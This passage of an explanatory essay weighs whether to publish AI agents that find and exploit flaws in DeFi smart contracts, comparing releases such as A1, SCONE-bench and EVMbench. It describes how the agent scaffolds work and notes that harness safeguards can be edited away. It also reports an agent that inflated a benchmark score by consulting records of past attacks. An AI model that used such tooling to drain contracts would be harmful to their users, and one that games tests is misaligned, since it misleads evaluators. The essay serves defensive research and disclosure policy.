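# Whether to publish AI tools that find exploitable flaws in decentralised finance

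## What are these tools, and why is a flaw in a live financial contract so dangerous?

Decentralised finance (DeFi) is a family of lending, trading and other financial services that run on public blockchains without a bank or broker. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, so no single company controls the record of who owns what. The services are smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain that hold and move assets according to rules in their code. Researchers have used large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots, to build tools that can find flaws in smart contracts and write working attacks on them. A project can use such a tool to find and fix flaws before a thief exploits them, but a thief can use the same tool to steal. Anyone who builds one therefore has to decide what to publish and whom to tell first.

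### Programs that hold money

Lending is the easiest case to follow. Suppose a contract lets anyone deposit ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and borrow dollar-pegged tokens worth up to 75% of the deposit. A user who deposits $1,000 of ether can borrow $750 at once. The tokens come from other users, who earn interest on them. Nobody checks the borrower's name or credit history, because the deposit secures the loan. If the price of ether drops too far, the rules allow someone else to pay off the debt and take the ether at a discount. The contract relies only on arithmetic for these steps, without the staff and legal department a bank would have behind each one.

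If a coding error makes the contract value every deposit at ten times its price, the contract will follow its rules exactly and lend $7,500 in tokens against the same $1,000 of ether. The borrower never comes back for the deposit, and the users who supplied the tokens bear the loss.

These contracts hold very large sums. Aave, the biggest decentralised lending service, held $16.36 billion on 10 November 2026 and had $11.89 billion in active loans, according to EconoTimes' *Aave’s Lending Markets Hold $16.36 Billion in TVL* (2026). TVL, or total value locked, is the dollar value of the assets in a service's contracts, and Saggese, Fröwis and colleagues describe it as a primary measure of the size of DeFi. TVL for the whole sector was $83.95 billion on 30 October, according to EconoTimes' *DeFi TVL Hits Lowest Since Aug. 21* (2026). It fell below $60 billion in early December, according to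 EconoTimes' *DeFi’s Aggregate Locked Value Drops Beneath $60 Billion* (2026). Lower token prices reduce TVL even when nobody withdraws anything, so such a drop does not necessarily mean that users left. Most of the money is on Ethereum and on blockchains that run the same type of contract. These held $66.11 billion on 13 November, including $40.24 billion on Ethereum itself, according to *EVM chain rankings by TVL* (2026) from the DeFi data service DefiLlama.

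By early December, DefiLlama's *Crypto hacks* (2026) had recorded $9.36 billion in cumulative DeFi losses from theft. Its total for all crypto thefts in 2026 alone is nearly as large, but $6.36 billion of that came from a single theft at Binance, a company-run exchange outside DeFi. Attacks have also become more frequent. DefiLlama's newsletter (2026) counted 99 hacks in the second quarter of 2026, more than in any earlier quarter, and errors in the services' own logic were by far the most common cause.

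### From flaw to loss

Anyone can read a live contract's balance and machine code from the blockchain. Many developers also publish the readable source code, because users have little other reason to trust an unknown program with their savings. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, who tested AI agents in a fellowship project at the AI company Anthropic, counted about 39,000 recently launched tokens that people traded on one blockchain in September 2025, of which about 23,500 had verified source code. An attacker can study a live contract for free and without leaving a trace, whereas studying a bank's systems usually requires breaking into them first.

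A flaw in a contract is also worth money directly, because the contract itself holds the assets. To price a flaw in ordinary software, researchers have to guess at the number of users, the damage further down the line and the cost of cleaning up. In November 2025 an attacker took more than $120 million of other users' funds from Balancer, an exchange service, by exploiting an error in the direction it rounded numbers. A large theft doesn't need a sophisticated flaw. Xiao and colleagues tried several measures of complexity across 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025, and found no meaningful correlation with the money an agent could take, which depended most on how much the contract held at the time.

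Stolen assets are seldom recovered. A bank can stop or reverse a suspicious payment, but a public blockchain has no operator responsible for doing so. Companies that issue dollar-pegged tokens can sometimes block an address, but a 2026 report by the security firm Blockaid, cited by EconoTimes, found no freezes or recoveries by that route across 60 major exploits.

Flaws in these contracts are also harder to repair than usual. Many contracts cannot be changed or paused after deployment, though some developers place a fixed contract in front of code that they can replace, and some build in a switch that pauses the service. *Prompt to Pwn* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore overstates the problem when it says that nobody can alter a contract after deployment and that any flaw is left permanently exposed.

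Someone who finds a flaw may also have nobody to tell, because developers can launch a contract without giving a name or an address. When Xiao and colleagues ran their agents on simulated copies of 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, the agents found two zero-days, flaws unknown to those responsible for the code. The researchers could find no way to reach the developer of one of the two contracts. Four days after the agent found that contract's flaw, someone else exploited it and took about $1,000. The sum was tiny, but the order of events would have been the same with a larger one.

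### What a flaw-finding agent consists of

An agent is a language model together with a scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. The model does the reading and writing, and the scaffold provides the instructions, the tools, and a control loop that feeds each result back to the model. Agents that look for flaws in contracts test possible exploits on a simulated copy of the blockchain that reproduces the real contracts and balances at a chosen moment, so the tests don't affect anyone's money.

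These tools work in rounds. The model reads the contract, guesses what could go wrong and writes a program to test the guess. The scaffold runs the program on the simulated chain and returns the result, including any point of failure, and the model tries again. *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) describes A1, an agent that can run on different models and has up to five rounds. The process produces either nothing or a proof of concept, which is working code that shows a flaw can be exploited, often with the amount of money it could take.

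How well these tools work depends heavily on the model. With the same scaffold, Gervais and Zhou got a success rate of about 54% on a set of past thefts from the most expensive model they tried, and 15 to 17% from the cheaper ones. Newer models have long since overtaken these, which date from mid-2025. *Prompt to Pwn* also found that the choice of model and the type of flaw mattered more than the wording of the instructions. A scaffold published last year may therefore be considerably more capable today with a newer model, even if its builders haven't changed it.

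These agents look for mistakes in public code and do not attempt some kinds of theft. Gervais and Zhou excluded flaws that an attacker can use only with a private key or an administrator's rights, and the Anthropic project excluded stolen keys and attacks that rely on deceiving people.

People looked for those mistakes long before language models could. Automated scanners such as Slither, Mythril and Oyente examine a contract's code for signs of weakness, and fuzzers run the contract on many generated inputs to see if it breaks. Scanners raise many false alarms and usually can't confirm that a thief could use what they flag. Fuzzers follow rules of thumb and struggle when an attack combines several steps. A1 reproduced about 63% of 27 past thefts, while a fuzzer called ItyFuzz reproduced 37%. Human auditors can reason about what a contract is supposed to do, which is where many of the costly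 errors lie, but they are slow, their quality varies, and there are far too many contracts for them to check. Developers deployed more than nine million on one blockchain in six months of 2025. An agent can do some of an auditor's reasoning at machine speed, but a language model by itself is not enough. Gervais and Zhou note that early attempts, which simply prompted a model for flaws, also produced a great many false alarms. The improvement came from making the model test its guesses by running them and accept the results.

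### Detection, proof and repair

Detecting a flaw means reporting that a contract probably has a weakness, and perhaps where it is. That report can be wrong. Proving the flaw means writing code that exploits it and showing that the code works. *Prompt to Pwn* treats detection and proof as different tasks because a working proof confirms that the weakness exists and gives some idea of how serious it is.

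Proofs differ in how much they show. In the *Prompt to Pwn* experiments, a proof counted as successful if it broke a safety rule on a simulated chain, for instance by changing a balance without permission, which falls short of a theft. In one case, the model showed only that anyone could create tokens with nothing behind them, while a human expert's proof for the same contract also converted the tokens into money. A1 and the agents in the Anthropic project faced a harsher test, in which an attempt counted only if the agent finished with more of the blockchain's own currency than it started with. The weaker kind of proof is often enough for a developer deciding whether to act. The stronger kind also shows how much users stand to lose, but producing it completes most of the work needed to steal the money.

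Repair means changing the contract so that the attack fails and everything else still works. A proof also helps with this, because the developer can run it again on the corrected code. Xiao and colleagues point out that the agents that exploit flaws can also help to patch them, and that their software can audit a contract before its developers deploy it. Repair is easier at that stage. After deployment, developers must write the correction, and somebody must also have the power to install it, pause the contract, or get the assets out in time.

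### The dual-use problem

Most security tools are dual-use, meaning they can serve both attack and defence, so the label alone doesn't settle much. The problem in DeFi is more specific, because the proof that convinces a developer can also help a thief. A developer who is warned about a flaw in a live contract has good reason to doubt the warning, since many are false, and acting on it may mean halting a service that many people depend on. A simulated exploit that works against the contract's current code and balances removes that doubt. But a thief would face the same conditions, so the more closely the simulation copies the real chain, the better the evidence is and the less work a thief has left to do.

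Defenders sometimes have to exploit a flaw themselves, to get the assets out before a thief does and return them to their owners. This happened with the other zero-day in the Anthropic project. The researchers wrote to the developers using contact details in the source code and got no answer. They were arranging a rescue with SEAL, a security group, when an anonymous white-hat (a person who looks for flaws in order to have them fixed or to rescue assets) recovered everything at risk and gave it back.

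Describing a flaw while keeping the proof private gives less protection than it used to. *Prompt to Pwn* gave five models the source code and information about where the flaw lay, much as a published description would, and left them to write the attack. On simple test contracts, the best model succeeded about two-thirds of the time. It did far worse on real contracts that thieves had hit, producing working proofs for four of 38 incidents. Later models need less help. Claude Opus 4.5, released by Anthropic in November 2025, had to find the flaws as well as exploit them, and in simulation it succeeded on 13 of 20 contracts that attackers had robbed after its training data cutoff. A short description of a flaw in a live contract may now be enough for a reader with a good agent to exploit it, at least when the flaw is simple.

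### What a team can publish or withhold

Knowledge of a particular flaw applies to one contract and any others that copied its code. It is most dangerous while the contract holds assets and nobody has acted, and much less dangerous once the developer has repaired the contract or someone has moved the assets to safety. Decisions about disclosing a flaw are therefore largely about when to tell people and whom to tell first.

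Releasing a tool that finds flaws is different from disclosing a single flaw. The tool isn't tied to one contract, so there is no particular developer to warn and no single repair to wait for. It works on contracts its builders never looked at, including ones not yet written. Once people have copies, its builders can't take it back. A team can also share the tool only in part, for example by describing the scaffold's design in a paper while keeping the code private, or by running the agent for approved users without giving anyone a copy.

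A team can also publish a measurement of how good the tool is. A score alone helps developers and regulators judge how worried to be and gives a thief little to work with. The team could publish the benchmark too, which is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule. SCONE-bench, the Anthropic project's benchmark, consists of the 405 contracts that attackers had already exploited, so its cases reveal no new victims. But for others to repeat the measurement, the team also has to supply the harness, the software that runs an agent on the benchmark in a closed environment and scores it. If the harness sets up a simulated chain, gives the agent its tools and checks whether the agent made money, it already contains a good part of a flaw-finding tool.

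## What have the builders of such tools published, and what have they kept back?

Builders of a flaw-finding agent can release several things separately: the paper about it, the test cases, the harness, the scaffold, the instructions that the scaffold passes to the model, and any flaws the agent found in live contracts. Most known teams have chosen something between publishing all of this and keeping the agent's existence secret, and two of them departed from a plan they had already announced.

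### The parts of a release

A paper can report only a tool's success rate and the cost of a run, or it can describe the scaffold in enough detail for a competent programmer to rebuild it. Any list of known decisions omits teams that publish no paper, so it makes the field look more open than it is.

Teams release test cases most readily. Many come from DeFiHackLabs, a public repository of past attacks written as scripts that anyone can rerun. Xiao and colleagues drew the 405 contracts of SCONE-bench from it, and *CyberChainBench* (2026) uses it to test whether agents can find, exploit and repair flaws. Such collections add selection, checking and a scoring rule to material that was already available, so publishing them gives a thief little that is new.

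A harness is closer to a working tool, though how close depends on what it simulates. SCONE-bench's harness copies a real blockchain. EVMbench is a benchmark that OpenAI built with the crypto investment firm Paradigm. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) says the benchmark sets up its contracts on a clean local chain and sometimes needs stand-ins for contracts that exist on the real chain. EVMbench's results therefore reveal less about live contracts, and its software is further from being usable against them.

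The instructions are the easiest part of a tool to copy or write afresh. *Prompt to Pwn* found that their wording mattered less than the choice of model, so a team that withholds only the instructions keeps back little. A specialised scaffold can matter much more. Cecuro, a firm that sells AI audits of smart contracts, compared its own agent with a basic coding agent running on the same model. Cecuro's agent detected the flaws in 92% of 90 exploited contracts and the basic one in 34%, according to Security Boulevard's *Purpose-Built AI Security Agent Detected 92% of DeFi Contracts Vulnerabilities*. If those figures hold, teams have good reason to withhold the scaffold.

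Teams have differed in how much they publish about flaws in live contracts. *EvoPoC* (2026), which presents an agent that detects flaws and writes proofs of concept, describes flaws only by general category and includes no working code against deployed contracts. Its builders intend to give the full system to vetted researchers and auditors, who may use it only on contracts they have permission to test. Xiao and colleagues published the exploit code for both of their zero-days. By then the rescue and the theft had happened, although neither event repaired the faulty code.

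Some developers have released their tools in full. Anyone can download Grieco's Quimera, which generates exploits for Ethereum contracts, and the auditing agent Hound. The table compares these releases with more cautious decisions, ordered roughly from most open to most closed.

| Project | Open to anyone | Held back or delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Quimera and Hound | The complete agents | No part of the agent |
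| EVMbench (OpenAI and Paradigm, February 2026) | Test cases with answers, tooling and harness | No part of the benchmark |
| SCONE-bench (Xiao and colleagues, December 2025) | Test cases at once, harness in May 2026 | The harness, for about five months |
| ReX (*Prompt to Pwn*, August 2025) | Paper, with code, instructions and raw data as supplementary material | Open-source release, until a journal or conference accepts the paper |
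| Cecuro (February 2026) | Test cases, evaluation framework and basic agent | The specialised agent |
| *EvoPoC* (May 2026) | Paper | The full system, which is for vetted users only |
| A1 (Gervais and Zhou, July 2025) | Paper, including a description that supports reimplementation | The code |

### A1 and the withdrawn promise

Gervais and Zhou first planned to release A1 as open-source code and said so in their draft of 8 July 2025, according to The Register's *At last, a use case for AI agents with sky-high ROI* (2025). When the reporter asked about the code, Zhou replied that they had removed the promise and that the corrected draft would appear the next day. Zhou explained that they were "not yet sure whether it's the right move" because A1 was so powerful and an attacker can earn far more from a flaw than an honest finder can.

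The worry was partly about what A1 might do in the future. A1 had reproduced past thefts, but Zhou told The Register that it had not yet found a zero-day. Zhou still called it "really close to a human hacker" because it produced working attacks, and expected it to improve as the models did. Waiting makes sense for a team in that position, since it can publish the code later.

Keeping A1 closed also fitted the paper's results. Gervais and Zhou assumed in their main analysis that only defenders had such a tool. They warned that attackers could come to dominate if both sides used it widely, and full release would have led to that wide use.

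Zhou's advice to DeFi projects is harder to reconcile with the decision. Zhou told The Register that projects should continuously run tools like A1 on their own contracts and not wait for outsiders to report flaws. A project that wanted to follow this advice could not download A1, so it would have had to build its own agent or find someone willing to run one for it.

The January 2026 version of the paper weakens the protection further. In it, Gervais and Zhou give what they call a "sanitized" description of how the agent works so that others can reimplement it. They left out API keys (the credentials for paid online services), proprietary logs and sensitive endpoints (the network addresses of services the agent connects to). These omissions protect the authors' accounts and systems but do not make a rebuilt agent any less useful to a thief.

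Withholding the code still has some effect, because anyone who wants a copy has to write the missing software, fix its errors and accept that it may perform worse than the original. This deters people with little skill or patience, though fewer than it once did, because language models have become very good at writing software from a description. It is least effective against organised groups with their own programmers. It also hinders honest users, since skill and determination have little to do with whether someone intends to steal. An auditor has to do the same rebuilding as a thief for a smaller reward, since in Gervais and Zhou's economic model an honest finder receives a tenth of what a thief would take.

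Gervais and Zhou do not appear to have released the code since. Both list a company, Decentralized Intelligence AG, alongside their universities, but that alone is not evidence that they withheld the code for commercial reasons. The reasons Zhou gave The Register were about the consequences of releasing it.

### The argument that attackers will build them anyway

Xiao and colleagues also worried about dual use but chose to publish. When they announced SCONE-bench in December 2025, the test cases were already online, and they promised the full harness within weeks. They argued that attackers already have strong financial reasons to build such tools, and that an open release lets defenders test and fix contracts first. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, released the harness with the dataset on 22 May, later than promised, and did not explain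 the delay.

As Xiao and colleagues described it in December, SCONE-bench includes a basic agent and a ready-made way to audit contracts before deployment, as well as a scoring program. Developers can use these straight away, which is more than Gervais and Zhou offered with A1. But anyone else can use them too, which reduces whatever protection still comes from keeping A1's code unpublished.

The claim about attackers' motives is hard to dispute, and a small team can clearly build such a system, since two academics built A1 and SCONE-bench came out of a research fellowship. But we can't infer from motive how many people will manage it, how soon, or how well. A free, tested harness can save a capable thief some work and attract others who would never have written one. The release does more good than harm only if defenders use it to prevent more theft than those attackers add. Xiao and colleagues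 did not try to measure either amount.

The argument also needs a limit, because otherwise it could justify publishing almost anything. Thieves have the same financial reason to look for flaws in particular live contracts, yet Xiao and colleagues looked for the developers first instead of publishing their zero-days at once.

Anthropic did not extend the argument to its models. In the same post that released the harness, Cheng and colleagues said that Claude Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits was one of the main reasons Anthropic kept it from general release. The company offered the model through a restricted programme called Project Glasswing instead. Releasing the harness but restricting the model is consistent if the test is how hard each is to build. A few good programmers can produce a harness, but very few companies can train such a model.

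That test is hard to apply at a single moment, because a harness remains useful as models improve. Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within six to twelve months. Anyone deciding in May 2026 whether to release a harness therefore had to consider what it would do with models the public could not yet use.

### An open test and a guarded model

OpenAI and Paradigm released EVMbench's tasks, tooling and evaluation framework on 18 February 2026. The benchmark draws on 117 serious flaws from 40 audits, mostly from open competitions in which auditors search published code for flaws. Some tasks come from the security review of Tempo, a blockchain for payments. Writing for Paradigm, Yukseloglu (2026) explained in *EVMbench* that each task has an answer key, which lets users confirm that a solution exists.

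OpenAI said one reason for the project was to let researchers track what agents can do in a field where the consequences have a clear monetary value. It also wants developers to start using agents in their own audits. Paradigm has already extended the harness into an auditing agent and put it on its website. Yukseloglu hopes that the benchmark, the harness and the agent will together speed up a move towards audits by agents.

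Paradigm's extension also confirms that turning a harness into a tool takes little work. Paradigm built its tool for defence, but anyone who downloads the open code is free to build one for other purposes.

The safeguards OpenAI listed include using old, publicly documented flaws, running the attacks on an isolated local chain, and restricting some unsafe commands in the harness. These measures prevent a test from causing accidental harm, but someone who has a copy of the software and can edit it can get around them. OpenAI guards against deliberate misuse through its models and the service that provides them, using safety training, automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced capabilities. Those protections do not apply when someone runs the harness with an open-weight model, a language model whose parameters anyone can download.

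OpenAI also announced $10 million in credits for using its models in cyber defence. The credits do little to offset the release, because OpenAI reserved none for DeFi and prioritised open-source software and critical infrastructure. A DeFi team doing good-faith security research can apply, but it competes with every other kind of defender. The credits also bring defenders to OpenAI's own product, but they are still useful to a team that needs them.

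### Flaws that are already public

*CyberChainBench* defends publication on narrower grounds. The benchmark includes working exploits, but all of them come from public incidents, and the affected contracts have already been patched, abandoned or drained. The exploits therefore give attackers nothing they could not already find, and defenders can use them to repeat the research.

This argument is convincing for most past thefts, but an abandoned contract may still hold assets, and a flaw in a drained contract may survive in others that share its code. In one SCONE-bench case, Xiao and colleagues found that a single flaw affected many contracts. *CyberChainBench* also counts detection and repair, two of its three tasks, as directly defensive. That is fair for repair, but a thief also has to detect a flaw before exploiting it, so whether detection is defensive depends on who does it.

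A larger problem arises when builders extend this defence from the test cases to the software. *Prompt to Pwn* tested its exploit-writing system, ReX, on standard test contracts and attacks that had already happened. To help others reproduce the results, the ReX team supplied its code, instructions and raw data as supplementary material and promised to make them open source once the paper was accepted. The data puts nobody new at risk, but the software could also be used against contracts that have not yet been attacked.

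One aim of *Prompt to Pwn* was to assess how readily novices could use language models for real attacks, and a free copy of tested software would presumably help a novice. Delaying release until the paper is accepted does little to reduce that risk, because reviewers mainly judge whether the research is sound, and acceptance doesn't fix the vulnerable contracts.

*SCDBench* (2026) is a benchmark for decompilers, programs that turn a contract's machine code back into readable code. Its builders used only contracts whose source code was already public, and they released the evaluation material "rather than an exploit-generation system". A benchmark for exploit-writing agents can't separate data from attack software as cleanly, because its harness can only score an agent by letting it attack something.

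### Checking the results

Reproducibility matters for practical as well as academic reasons, because a headline score can be badly wrong. In *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, the venture investor a16z crypto describes asking an ordinary coding agent to reproduce 20 past price-manipulation attacks. The agent succeeded in ten cases, but the testers then found that it had been consulting records of the real attacks. When they cut off that information, it succeeded in two.

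Open release let outsiders find problems in EVMbench quickly. Within two weeks, the audit firm OpenZeppelin (2026) had reviewed the dataset and reported that at least four of the flaws rated high-severity could not be exploited in practice. It still welcomed the benchmark as a step towards common standards. In March, *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) found that the rankings of agents were unstable. It also disputed a central conclusion of the original work, that agents have more trouble finding flaws than exploiting them. In its 110 pairings of an agent with a real incident, no agent completed an attack.

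OpenAI now counts 117 flaws in EVMbench, three fewer than *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* reported, possibly because it has removed some faulty entries.

Errors like these can lead a team to overestimate its agent and keep back something defenders could safely use, or to underestimate it and publish something dangerous. Outsiders would have to rebuild A1 before they could correct Gervais and Zhou in the same way. Even with the original code, they might not get identical results, because A1 depends on commercial models and online services that their owners can change or withdraw, as Gervais and Zhou acknowledge.

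Publishing test cases also makes skill harder to measure, because later models may see the answers during training and a good score could then reflect memory more than skill. An open benchmark of past thefts therefore needs a steady supply of new cases to stay informative. To account for this, Xiao and colleagues reported separate results for thefts that took place after the models' training data ended. For the newer test in May 2026, Cheng and colleagues used only 12 cases, all reported since the start of the year.

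### Withholding as a business decision

Cecuro said it withheld its specialised agent to prevent its misuse as an attack tool. It published the 90 test cases, the evaluation framework and the basic agent, and the benchmark is in its public code repository as DVBench. The company says this lets any researcher validate its claims. Researchers can use the release to check the basic agent's 34% score, but running that agent cannot confirm the 92% claimed for the specialised one.

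The concern about misuse is reasonable, but the published evidence for it is incomplete. Cecuro referred to the risks of releasing "autonomous exploit tooling" in a statement that Security Boulevard quoted. However, the 92% is a score for detecting flaws and doesn't show that the agent can write exploits. Reliable detection would still help a thief, who could have another agent use the result to write the attack.

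Cecuro sells audits by AI, so it would have good reason to keep its best agent from competitors even if nobody stole cryptocurrency. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the decision alone whether competition or the risk of theft mattered more.

Such a firm can also use open benchmarks as advertising. Cecuro's March press release, *Five AI Agents Unanimously Confirmed a Security Vulnerability* (2026), described the company as the leader on both EVMbench and SCONE-bench. It also reported that general-purpose AI had produced 93 findings in three live competitions, none of them valid. In June, Cecuro (2026) announced that it had detected 91.45% of the flaws in EVMbench, more than double the rate of the best general-purpose model.

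Readers of such an announcement cannot run the agent and have to trust that it had no access to EVMbench's published answers. There is no reason to suspect Cecuro of cheating, but a16z crypto's first run unintentionally produced an inflated score.

Other participants also have commercial interests. OpenAI and Anthropic sell models that people can run in the harnesses they released, Paradigm invests in crypto businesses, and OpenZeppelin sells audits that cheaper AI reviews may undercut. Their arguments can still be right. Outsiders can examine EVMbench and SCONE-bench for themselves, but they have to take more on trust when a firm keeps its agent closed.

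The builder of a closed system can have it checked without releasing it publicly. Cheng and colleagues describe how Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley's benchmark of attacks on a web browser component. Anthropic ran the model and gave the results and full transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. An audit firm could do the same with its agent. The transcripts would reveal something about how the agent works, but the firm could ask the examiner to keep them private and publish only the score.

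## How much would a published tool add to what attackers already have?

The relevant risk in deciding whether to publish a tool is its marginal risk, the harm its release would add beyond what people could already do without it. In principle, this is the difference between forecast losses with publication and without it over the same period. A tool's success rate isn't enough to estimate this risk, because a mediocre tool that gives thieves a new ability may add more harm than an excellent one that resembles what they already have. Any benefit to defenders is a separate amount to weigh against that harm.

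This example uses invented numbers to show how marginal risk can change. Suppose a general coding agent that anyone can rent finds the flaws in 30 of 100 faulty contracts, and a new specialised tool finds them in 90. Publishing the tool exposes up to 60 more contracts to a thief who would otherwise use the general agent. It adds nothing for a thief who has privately built an equally good tool. A year later, better models might let the general agent find 80 and the specialised tool 95. The specialised tool would then add only 15, even though it had become more powerful.

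Adding up what each new attacker could steal would overstate the risk, because a contract can only be emptied once. If publishing a tool only changes which thief empties the contract, the contract's users are no worse off.

The right comparison also depends on what the team releases. A new model should be compared with the best model attackers can already use, and the gap between the two can be wide because few companies can train a leading model. A specialised scaffold should be compared with an ordinary coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI or the open-source OpenCode, running on the same model. A benchmark should be compared with the public archive of past attacks and the testing software that contract developers already use.

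### The first tests

Gervais and Zhou tested A1 on 36 past thefts, running six models twice on each, for a total of 432 runs. A1 reproduced 26 of the thefts, including 17 of the 27 that came from an existing benchmark, VERITE. It reproduced one theft in 11 of 12 runs but four others only once each, so a thief with one model and one attempt at each theft would have done much worse than 17 out of 27. A1 took $9.33 million in simulation, $8.59 million of it from a single theft.

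In SCONE-bench, Xiao and colleagues gave each agent an hour and a large starting balance for each attempt, and counted the best of eight attempts. Ten models together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts. Of the contracts robbed after the models' training data ended, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19, about 56%, for up to $4.6 million in simulation. A year earlier, the best agents had exploited 2%, for about $5,000.

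Two of the 19 cases made up 92% of the value. Xiao and colleagues calculated that the money agents could take had doubled every 1.3 months, but a trend in dollars depends heavily on one or two rich contracts. In the richest case, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million from the same flaw, because Opus 4.5 attacked more of the contracts that shared it. The two results would be equal in a count of successes.

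EVMbench scores exploitation, detection and repair separately. In OpenAI's revised figures, the best agent, running GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 71.0% on exploitation, while GPT-5, released about six months earlier, scored 33.3%. Agents did much worse on the other tasks, with best scores at launch of 45.6% for detection and 41.5% for repair, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. OpenAI says this is because exploitation has an obvious goal, so the agent keeps trying until it has the money, whereas an agent looking for flaws sometimes stops after the first one. The exploitation score is based on only about two dozen flaws, far fewer than the detection score.

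All three tests used code already known to be faulty, unlike most live contracts. Xiao and colleagues searched 2,849 recent contracts and found only two that their agents could exploit. A 51% success rate on past thefts therefore doesn't mean that half of all live contracts are open to attack.

### Memory and unfamiliar code

Memory may have raised the scores on EVMbench. OpenZeppelin (2026) pointed out that the benchmark cuts agents off from the web during a test but cannot remove what they learned in training. Most of the flaws it tests for come from public audits in 2024 and 2025, and the training data of the leading models ran to May or August 2025. OpenZeppelin then examined the most recent audits, where memory was least likely to help, and found the four supposedly serious flaws that nobody could exploit, so that part of the dataset had errors too.

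*Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, by researchers at Zhejiang University and the security firm BlockSec, tried to avoid the problem by using 22 real thefts from after mid-February 2026, when training had ended for every model in the test. The best agent detected the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases that the researchers could grade, or 65%. Five agents then had six hours to exploit each of the 22 contracts, and none made a profit on any. They mostly read code and queried the chain without settling on a plan. BlockSec has a stake in the conclusion that agents can't replace human auditors, but it published its scripts and data so others can check them.

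These results help show which kind of tool is riskier to publish. In EVMbench, hints about the flaws raised one agent's exploitation score from 65.2% to 95.7%, which fits the original conclusion that finding flaws is the main obstacle. If that holds for live contracts, a good detector would help a thief most. In BlockSec's test, the agents found many flaws but couldn't exploit them, so software that writes exploits would help more in that situation. Both conclusions may be right for the cases they cover, because flaws from audit competitions often follow familiar patterns, while the hardest of the real thefts depended on how several contracts worked together.

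In *CyberChainBench*, detection scores were 12 to 16 points lower on thefts from 2025 onwards, which the models had not seen in training, than on older ones. Exploitation scores were only 2 to 6 points lower. A model that has read about an incident can name the flaw from memory, but it still has to write code that works. Memory of past incidents is therefore a weaker explanation for high exploitation scores than for high detection scores, although the exploitation task told agents which function was faulty and what type of flaw it had.

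### Claude Mythos Preview and after

Newer models have beaten all the early results. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 new thefts, again counting the best of eight attempts. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 and took $35 million in simulation, about $15 million more than the next-best model. It was the only model to succeed on one of the thefts, and only Claude Opus 4.7 matched it on another. Since Opus 4.5, the simulated revenue of Anthropic's models has doubled every 0.7 months, faster than before.

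Twelve cases are too few to show that the model almost never fails. A model that succeeded on 80% of such contracts would still exploit all 12 about 7% of the time. Even so, the result is very different from BlockSec's failures in all 110 attempts two or three months earlier.

A stronger model explains part of the difference, but probably not all of it. The next-best model in Anthropic's test also took about $20 million, from thefts too recent to be in its training data. SCONE-bench's harness gives the agent the source code, information about balances and markets, and plenty of starting money, while BlockSec's agents had to collect information from the chain and obtain the tokens they needed. Nobody has run both set-ups on the same thefts, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the model rather than the extra help.

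The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) attributes this lead mainly to the model's ability to write exploits. Whether the model finds more flaws for the same money is less clear, because companies also spent much more on the search when they got access to it. SCONE-bench contributed to the measured lead, but the index seems to compare Mythos Preview's score on 12 new cases with other models' scores on the original 405, which are not really comparable. Claude Mythos 5, released in June, was modestly better than Mythos Preview.

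The marginal risk of a specialised tool changes even if its builders do nothing, because each new general-purpose model that attackers can use raises the level they could reach without the tool. For example, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model that turned out to be strikingly good at security work.

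### What the scaffold contributes

A team deciding whether to release a scaffold needs to know how much of the tool's performance comes from the scaffold and how much from the model. Several tests changed one while keeping the other the same.

| Test | Kept the same | Changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gervais and Zhou | A1 scaffold | Model | 15 to 17% success with the cheaper models, 54% with the most expensive |
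| *EvoPoC* | EvoPoC scaffold | Model | 69 to 79 of 88 thefts reproduced |
| *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* | Model | General coding agent | Detection differed by up to 5 percentage points |
| Security Boulevard, on Cecuro | Model | Basic or specialised agent | 34% or 92% of flawed contracts detected |
| *EvoPoC* | Model | A1 or EvoPoC | 15 or 29 of 31 thefts reproduced |

Swapping one general coding agent for another made little difference. The two specialised scaffolds appear to add much more, but the evidence for each comes from the people who built it. Cecuro, which sells its agent, tested it with GPT-5.1 on thefts from October 2024 onwards. Its detection rates don't account for false alarms, so a tool that flagged every line of code would score 100%.

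*EvoPoC*, a paper mostly by university researchers, gives Cecuro's claim some support from outside the company. With the paper's scaffold, the older GPT-4o reproduced 70 thefts and GPT-5 reproduced 69, so a good scaffold seems able to make up for a weaker model. When the researchers removed the scaffold's organised store of security knowledge, GPT-5 reproduced none of the 88 thefts. With only part of that store, it detected 80 flaws but exploited just one.

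Those figures overstate what publishing EvoPoC would add, because they compare it with deliberately weakened versions of itself. A thief without EvoPoC would use an ordinary coding agent, which has its own ways of searching and testing. Testing on past thefts may also have favoured EvoPoC, since it may have remembered some of them. Memory can't explain all its results, though, because it also found 21 previously unknown flaws in five projects through a bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting flaws. The developers have confirmed or fixed 16 of them.

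The specialised scaffolds showed these large advantages on models that are now old. Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 recent thefts with SCONE-bench's own harness, so a better scaffold could not have improved its score. The pattern is similar for attacks on a web browser component, where Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview took full control in 21 of 41 cases with the benchmark's standard harness. The only other model on the public leaderboard to take full control in any case did so in two, and it needed a proprietary scaffold.

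A specialised scaffold may still matter for harder targets. OpenAI notes that many widely used contracts have had much more scrutiny than those in EVMbench and may be harder to exploit. If general agents can already exploit carelessly written code, a specialised tool's advantage may increasingly be against carefully audited contracts, some of which hold far more money. None of these tests directly measures how much a specialised tool helps against those contracts.

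### What a benchmark contributes

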